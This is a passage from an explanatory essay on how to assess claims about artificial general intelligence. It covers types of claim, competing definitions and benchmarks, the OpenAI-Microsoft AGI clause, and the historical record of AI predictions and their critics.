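# How to assess the credibility of claims about building general intelligence

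## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad ability at about the human level, unlike a program that only does one thing well, such as play chess. Researchers have wanted to build such a machine since the 1950s. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the name to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that rival the human brain and could stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. The computer scientist Shane Legg coined the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. At first, the term was used mostly by a small community of researchers. It now influences enormous investments, and *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how its meaning has changed: by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago,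 while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

So to judge an announcement about AGI, readers need to know what kind of statement the speaker is making and which definition of AGI the speaker has in mind.

### Four kinds of claim

A possibility claim is a claim about whether AGI can be built at all. In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed that AI is impossible. Any consistent formal system of a certain strength has a "Gödel sentence", which is true but which the system cannot prove. His argument was that a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, whereas a human can. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses this as one of its examples. A claim of impossibility needs an argument that covers every machine anyone could build, and a single working AGI would refute it. The claim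 that AGI is possible is hard to refute, because no number of failed attempts would disprove it.

A route claim is a claim that a particular method or research programme (a series of theories and experiments that share core assumptions and are developed over years) will lead to AGI. One example is the claim that engineers could build AGI by scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Evidence for a route claim has to concern the method itself. Researchers run ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They also attempt replications, in which people try to obtain a reported result again, preferably without the involvement of the original researchers.

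A date claim is about when AGI, or some milestone on the way, will exist. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would have a 30% pass rate on what became known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Once the date arrives, people can check such a claim if they agree on what was supposed to happen. Until then the evidence is indirect. One can start with the base rate, which is how often claims of this kind have turned out true, and adjust for each new finding by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false.

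An arrival claim is a claim that an existing system is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made one in 2023 about the large language models of the time, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI came close to making one in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. An arrival claim requires tests of the system against a standard set beforehand. The standard is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

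The stronger of these claims imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Anyone who says AGI has arrived must also accept that it is possible and that at least one method of building it has worked. But a company can miss its deadline and still have the right method, so refuting a predicted date doesn't show that the method is hopeless. The failure of one method also doesn't rule out the others. An argument that AGI is possible in principle isn't enough to justify predicting a particular year.

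Armstrong and his co-authors divided the field somewhat differently. Their subject was predictions, by which they meant any falsifiable statement about future AI, and they found four types:

- timelines and outcome predictions, which give dates for milestones;
- scenarios, which are conditional, for example that cheap and easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment;
- plans, which are claims that a specific course of action would reach a specific goal;
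- issues and metastatements, a mixed category that takes in impossibility results, problems with particular approaches and remarks about the whole field.

In the 2014 list, date claims are timelines, route claims are mostly plans, and possibility claims belong with issues and metastatements. Some claims fit more than one category. The list counts as an issue the claim that nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, but this is also a negative route claim, because it rules out every method that lacks the new understanding. Arrival claims have no place in the list because they concern the present. Scenarios matter here mainly as a source of confusion, since describing at length what AGI would do to the economy gives no evidence that anyone can build it.

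### What the main definitions measure

The best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the definition to something measurable, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out two difficulties in *Position: Levels of AGI*. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence have no clear market value. A system might also be able to do a job but never be used for it, for legal or social reasons, so counting the jobs replaced would miss that ability.

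The wording also varies. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Fortune (2025) summarised the public definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. These small differences in wording have large practical effects. "Cognitive" removes physical labour from the test, and "as well as" lowers the standard from outperforming people to matching them.

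Morris and her colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind proposed levels in place of a single threshold. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. The levels above that are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman". A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and may do better on some. It must be able to learn new skills but need not perform physical tasks. In September 2023 the group placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging AGI". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that the scheme has many grades of performance but only two of generality,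 narrow and general, and propose five grades of generality instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Its test covers ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. These are derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence test results. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

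A single percentage depends on how its parts are averaged, so it is less exact than it looks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them, so that a strength in one area cannot make up for a weakness in another. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in culture. The ordinary average is 80 and the geometric one is 6.3, which is still generous because a strict geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Which rule is right depends on whether a mind that cannot form lasting memories is about half of a general intelligence or none at all, and no test result can answer that.

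François Chollet rejected the measurement of skill altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can buy skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data, and that a high score obtained like this shows little about intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice. For that last quantity he gave a formula:

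*generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)*

*S* is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and *T* is the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice. *H(S)* is the length of *S*, and *H(S | T)* is the length of the shortest program that produces a good enough test solution when given *T*. The difficulty is zero if the practice solution already passes the test and close to one if it hardly helps. There is no general procedure for computing *H*, so the formula illustrates the idea but doesn't provide a way to calculate the difficulty.

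The practical version is a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the latest set and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test-taker gets an unfamiliar game on a grid, with no instructions or stated goal, and the foundation compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need. The score doesn't include internal computation between moves, however much a system does, which is a debatable choice for a measure of efficiency (the foundation itself calls it "opinionated").

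The comparison group also changes from one definition to the next. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so for an English writing task, only adults who write English fluently count. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. The same system could pass against one of these groups and fail against another.

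### One system, several verdicts

Morris and her colleagues placed other people's definitions on their scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count a system as AGI at "Emerging". Legg's definition, the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, corresponds roughly to "Competent". OpenAI's Charter fits "Exceptional" better. The same OpenAI chatbot from 2023 was therefore AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition and three levels short of it by OpenAI's, so the two sides could agree about everything it did and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

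Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, turned this kind of disagreement into a procedure called DAF-AGI. The paper is a preprint, which means that the author made it public without peer review, the assessment of a paper or grant proposal by other researchers before publication or funding. The procedure rates definitions, not machines, as low, partial or high on five criteria:

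- Testability: could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
- Generality: does it require breadth, over a range of domains fixed in advance or in conditions the system was not prepared for?
- Autonomy: is it clear whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- Comparison: better than which humans, at what?
- Stability: will the same rule give comparable results in later years?

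An unscored audit of the people behind the definition accompanies the ratings. It covers who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones refuses to add any of this up, and does not treat an author's stake in the verdict as proof that the definition is bad. Similarly, a safety standard written by the firm it regulates may be technically sound, but the public has grounds to want a second opinion.

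Aguilera Briones then tested a typical claim that AGI has arrived: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Current" means the systems covered in sources from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger systems have appeared since.

| What the definition counts | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Are the systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
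| Performance on chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | Yes, if one accepts the tasks |
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | No, because of gaps such as memory |
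| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |

A further position, that AGI has no single definition worth having, yields no verdict.

The table is too weak to show that the claim holds only under a bad definition. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, gave the ratings and ran the demonstration, and concedes that nobody knows whether other raters would agree. The definition in the top row is the author's own reconstruction of a common argument, and no particular person put it forward in that form. The evidence in the bottom row comes from the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, that entry used a small model with 4 billion parameters, so its score is a poor guide to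 what the leading systems of the time could do. But the disagreement among the verdicts does not depend on the ratings, and anyone can confirm it from the original papers.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years the definition of AGI also had legal force. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would have no commercial rights to what came after AGI. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI, as quoted in Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), was almost word for word the one in the Charter. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early.

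Under a later agreement, from 2023, AGI would reportedly count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes this account from the news site The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the "valuable work" definition.

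The profit test is far more concrete than the Charter, but it has very little construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build a generally intelligent machine and earn nothing because five competitors had the same thing. The test was also somewhat less objective than the dollar figure makes it seem. If the reported wording is right, the systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profit, and somebody would have had to judge whether they had it.

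In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also ran until AGI. Yet neither chief executive had much faith in the concept. According to The Decoder, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed the idea of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

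The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence, no longer exclusive, through 2032. GeekWire cites a report that puts the cap at $38 billion. Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the companies have not explained why they made the change or whether the panel still has a role. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had tried a general phrase, reportedly a sum of money, and a panel of experts before tying the payments to a calendar date and a cap.

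### Making a claim checkable

Most claims about AGI don't come with precise terms, so the listener has to supply them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the part of a claim that could turn out false. Lucas's argument sets no limit on what a machine could actually do, but they extract from it the modest prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They treat Bruce Edmonds's argument the same way. Mathematicians have proved that no problem-solving method beats all others on every conceivable problem, and Edmonds concluded from this that there can be no universal intelligence. Even if he is right, a machine could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

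The extracted claim is usually weaker than the original, and the person who made the original may not accept it. Armstrong and colleagues warn against using the method to exaggerate an opponent's claim or weaken a friend's. The aim is to find the most reasonable version of the claim that could still turn out to be false.

Suppose a company announces that its next model "will be as intelligent as a person". This has no agreed test, no comparison group and no deadline. The evaluation method that Burnell and colleagues propose is enough to fix most of it:

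> By 31 December 2027, the version of the company's model on public sale that day will score above the median of 1,000 adults in each of ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The adults will be a representative sample of people who have completed upper secondary education. An outside laboratory will choose the tasks and keep them secret from the company. It will give the model and the adults the same instructions and access to tools, and run the model several times on each task. If the model scores at or below the median in any faculty, the claim is false.

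Naming the version on sale stops the company from substituting a special model for the test. The secret tasks make this a held-out test, meaning that the developer never had the tasks and so can't have fitted the system to them. Repeated runs are needed because a model's performance on the same task can vary widely between attempts. The laboratory would also have to state its margin of error, since a result just above the median might be luck.

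Tools are the hardest condition to settle. A modern AI product is a model plus a harness, the software that sets its tools, its memory and how it takes the test. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole product because that is what people use, but they admit this is a little like deciding that someone has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. The version of the claim above allows the adults to use tools too. Someone else could deny tools to both the adults and the AI, but that would test a different claim.

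The 1,000 adults and the deadline are arbitrary, and the company could reasonably negotiate over them before the test, but not after. A more serious problem is that some of the tests do not exist yet. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. Until somebody fills those gaps, the company can make a checkable claim about some of the ten faculties, but not about general intelligence by this standard.

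## How have earlier claims and dismissals turned out?

People have made and dismissed claims about general machine intelligence for more than seventy years, and we can now check some of their predictions because the dates have passed. Optimists and sceptics have both done badly. But the record is harder to interpret than it looks, because researchers misread the best-known collection of past predictions and later writers distorted several of the most famous quotations.

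### The prediction database

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the online literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed those dates.

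Armstrong first had to reduce each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a group of experts. He used predictions of partial or superintelligent AI without adjusting their dates. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years". The research group AI Impacts, which later cleaned up the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, notes that a person who expects AI "in about 100 years" probably agrees with one who expects it "within about 100 years", but the method could put them 50 years apart.

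The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average) of 26 years, and they did not converge over time. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. The dates are so spread out that many of these people must be wrong by decades, whichever date turns out to be right.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding rests on a mistake. The spreadsheet recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala read the entry "expert authority" as "expert". As a result, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil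 and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). He still thinks that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree widely, many of their predictions have already failed, and psychologists have found that expertise develops badly under such conditions.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the predictor's actual field:

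| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups seem to differ. AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that career. The table can't show which explanation is correct or which group was right. In the cleaned-up data, the median date by which people thought AI more likely than not is 2037, so most of the predicted dates have not yet passed.

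Resemblance to failed predictions also doesn't show that recent predictions have the same faults. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that they did, because the 15 predictions already known to be wrong looked much like all the others. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that known failures are not a fair sample, since they include too many short-range predictions, which fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2011 six of the nine have failed. Half of those six are ten-year predictions, although ten-year predictions make up only a third of the total.

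The 95 predictions also came from a fairly small circle. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and statements that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, ending up with 65. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of these came from three groups: 5 from the first AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on a website created by MIRI. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have produced a different list.

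People with surprising views also have more reason to publish predictions. All six of the public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away. But in a survey that the British researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, 17 specialists expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50, according to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*. They had no options between 20 and 50, so the answers are crude, but most specialists were clearly more cautious than the ones people still quote. Those who chose 50 years were predicting a date around 2023. They were almost exactly right if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were correct that year to call the existing language models AGI, but too early by the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

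### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study thinking machines for two months at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. The researchers conjectured that every feature of intelligence could "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They promised "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems by the end of the summer, a more modest claim than the proposal is remembered for.

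The evidence behind the proposal was mostly the proposers' experience. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's 701 computer, Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve cells, and John McCarthy worked on the mathematics of computation. Armstrong and colleagues think the plan would have looked sound at the time. It broke the problem into sensible parts, and computers were already doing calculations that had seemed to require great skill, so nobody had a strong reason to think understanding English would be much harder. The Rockefeller Foundation was more doubtful. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that McCarthy asked for $13,500 and the foundation offered $7,500, which its director of biological and medical research called "a modest gamble".

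The 1956 Dartmouth summer project did not produce the advance its proposers expected. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Solomonoff, draws on participants' notes and reports that only three people stayed for all eight weeks and that between three and about eight came to the daily sessions. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy blames the halved budget and, above all, the participants for keeping to their own research plans. The most impressive work came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who visited for a few days with a program that proved theorems in logic.

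The proposal's longer-term record is more mixed. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that none of its tasks had been completed "even today". That is now out of date, since language models write fluently and solve many problems that once required people. But they learned to do so from enormous numbers of examples, without anyone first describing precisely how language works. The conjecture as the proposers worded it therefore remains unproven, even though much of what they hoped for has happened.

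They were also wrong about hardware. They thought the major obstacle was that people couldn't write programs that made full use of existing machines. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory. The small 2025 puzzle-solving model from the previous section has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than 50,000 for every bit in the 701's memory.

### Dates that passed

Simon soon made predictions that were much easier to check. In 1957 he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*.

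The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly changed his forecast for advanced machine intelligence. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more likely than not before the end of the century, and by 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. He at least stated his uncertainty, but 2004, the end of that range, passed without such a machine.

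Two other famous failed predictions are less certain than they seem. Darrach (1970), in the magazine *Life*, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found that the article also misspelled the name of its robot, greatly exaggerated what the robot could do, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant AGI. Even without these two quotations, there is enough evidence of over-optimism from the period. In 1967, for example, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially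 solved" within a generation.

### Dreyfus's attack

The best-known early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. His RAND Corporation paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described a recurring pattern in the field of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. For example, Simon and his colleagues had announced a chess program that was "good in the opening", but in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had predicted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they had not. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations.

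Dreyfus then tried to explain the pattern. He argued that people process information in three ways that digital computers can't reproduce:

- They keep countless facts at the edge of consciousness without listing them. Somebody betting on a horse can suddenly see that the jockey's quarrel with the owner matters, whereas a program would have to check every possibly relevant fact in turn and would never finish.
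- They tell what is essential to a problem from what isn't, even before the problem is well defined.
- They tolerate ambiguity, and make the meaning of a word only as precise as the situation requires.

He used this to forecast progress in four areas. He expected computers to manage simple association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses. He expected only limited progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess and Go. He called everyday activities without fixed rules, including using natural language, "totally intractable".

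Researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's 1965 paper. Papert (1968) replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, which mocked an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers until he read the 1965 paper. He now thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1966 an official committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and none "in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled funding for machine translation. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had accepted that general intelligence would be far harder than they had thought.

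Dreyfus was wrong about the long run. Digital computers now play chess and Go better than any human, and they translate and converse in natural language. Muehlhauser partly defends him, arguing that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the time. Armstrong and colleagues read him as setting a limit on digital machines however they are programmed. The text mostly supports their reading. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer "by definition" lacks tolerance for ambiguity, and that machines able to do the everyday tasks "could not be digital computers". But he also quoted with approval Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a machine in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on digital computers.

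Critics get misquoted as well. *MacHack Attack*, an article on a chess website, says Dreyfus claimed that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. In 1965 he actually wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess", which described only the programs of the time. That soon stopped being true. Two years later Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, lost to a program called Mac Hack, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017).

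### Why the better credentials lost

Armstrong and colleagues (2014) find the contrast between these two cases puzzling. The Dartmouth proposers were leading experts with a well-organised plan, while Dreyfus was a rude outsider with no background in computing who contradicted nearly everyone who knew the subject. By any ordinary standard of credibility the proposal deserved more trust, yet for decades Dreyfus was closer to the truth. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to judge the accuracy of outsiders, and that the experts of 1965 should at least have admitted that Dreyfus might be right.

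Dreyfus said where AI programs would get stuck and why, which someone who merely says no can't do. A reader of the online analysis *AI prediction case study 2* thought there was nothing to learn from him because he always said no. Similarly, if three quarters of the items in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" is 75% accurate but can't tell the classes apart. The objection would be a good one if Dreyfus had only said no.

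The evidence available to each side partly explains the puzzle. In 1955 there were hardly any results to consult. By 1965 Dreyfus had ten years of them, and he compared earlier announcements with what the programs could do, which many of the optimists had not done. Anyone could have recognized this as a sign of quality at the time, whatever they thought of his philosophy. He went wrong when he moved from the failures of existing programs to the limits of all digital computers, where he had no comparable record to check.

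### Japan's Fifth Generation and the neural networks

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored funding it had cut in the 1970s. Some of the enthusiasm was justified, because companies were beginning to profit from expert systems, which are programs that apply the rules used by human specialists to one narrow task. One of them, R1, prepared orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

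The ten years passed without a generally intelligent computer. In 2006 McCarthy wrote that there was still no "well accepted plausible plan" for reaching human-level AI. But Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about narrow commercial programs, and the prediction database contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, so it would be a mistake to count the whole boom as a failed promise of AGI. Senior researchers also warned of trouble. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott worried that inflated expectations would end in an "AI winter".

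People were too pessimistic about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. These programs consist of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and learn from examples. The Dartmouth proposal listed them among its topics and reported "partial results". In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple versions could do. Research funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing, according to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser cites.

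The sceptics had evidence. Simulated networks in the early 1960s had at most a few thousand units, while the brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and nobody knew how to connect even the units they had. But the proofs did not cover larger and more complicated networks. When a dismissal causes funders to withdraw, the lack of progress that follows is weak evidence that the dismissal was correct, because few people are left working on the problem.

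Shannon judged the matter better than most. In 1963 he called the approach important, with "a long-range future", but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He treated whether the approach was worth pursuing and when it would produce results as separate questions.

### Hindsight and the choice of comparison

The outcomes of these stories can seem obvious because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once one knows that it happened. People even misremember their own predictions as having been right. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend judging an old claim only by what people knew at the time and the words they wrote then, leaving out later clarifications. Muehlhauser tried this with Dreyfus and guessed that Dreyfus would have persuaded him in 1965. But he admits that he can't know, since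 he might never have opened a report by a philosopher who attacked prestigious computer scientists.

Forecasters are especially poor judges of their own predictions. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split it into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, allowing two extra years. In 42% of their assessments, the volunteers rated the statement true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

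Even with fair scoring, a base rate depends on which past cases one counts as similar. A reader of the companion piece, *AI prediction case study 1*, argued that the Dartmouth proposal was really a project estimate, with a staff, a budget and a schedule. He would compare it with other ambitious projects, such as the Fifth Generation, which failed, and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He left out the Moon landing because he thought it only scaled up known methods. Someone who believes that AGI also requires only more computing power would include the Moon landing and get a more encouraging base rate.

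In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguished "grind", hard work whose results people can roughly schedule, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved. If AGI depends on several such discoveries, the schedules of past projects are a poor guide to when it will arrive, and it could come earlier or later than they suggest.

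The verdict depends just as much on what counts as success. Simon's chess prediction could count as a failure or a success, because a computer did beat the world champion, but thirty years later than he predicted. The same is true of the sceptics' record. The 1966 committee said only that good machine translation was not close, which was right, while Dreyfus was wrong to call natural language intractable for digital computers. In these cases, people who promised results within a few years did badly, as did those who ruled them out for good.

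That pattern comes from a handful of cases that writers retell because the mistakes were so striking. Modest forecasts that turned out roughly right, like Shannon's, rarely become famous, so a base rate taken from well-known stories will probably make both sides look less accurate than they were. It would be fairer to choose the kind of claim, the period and the test of success before looking up what happened.

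## What should a serious research programme be able to show?

A base rate describes a whole class of claims, so judging one particular route to AGI means examining the programme itself, usually years before anyone can know whether it will succeed. Philosophers of science have long worked on the similar problem of telling good science from bad while the results are still coming in.

### Predictions that could fail

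In 1919 Karl Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately attributed the case to feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as further experience.

Popper (1962), in *Popper’s Account of Scientific Theories*, uses an example to show how easy it is to find confirmations of a theory. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save it. Adler could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A theory that fits whatever people do can't be used to predict what they will do next.

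Einstein's theory of gravitation made the risky prediction that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and if they had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if people who didn't hold the theory would have expected the opposite. He also said that supporters can always rescue a refuted theory by adding an assumption, but that this makes the theory less scientific.

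By this standard, a company that predicts its next model will be better than its last has predicted almost nothing, since its rivals expect the same. It would make a risky prediction if it named a task that every current system fails and said how much computing power would be enough to solve it.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's test rejected theories too quickly. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it couldn't properly explain the motion of the moon, but physicists were right to keep it anyway. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that we should judge whole research programmes rather than single theories.

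A research programme in Imre Lakatos's sense has a "hard core" of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its calculated path, Newtonians look for an unknown planet pulling on it before they doubt the law of gravitation. The hard core of an AGI programme might be the idea that a large enough network trained to predict text will become generally intelligent. If a model disappoints, its builders can blame the training data, the network's design or a lack of computing power, and they may be right.

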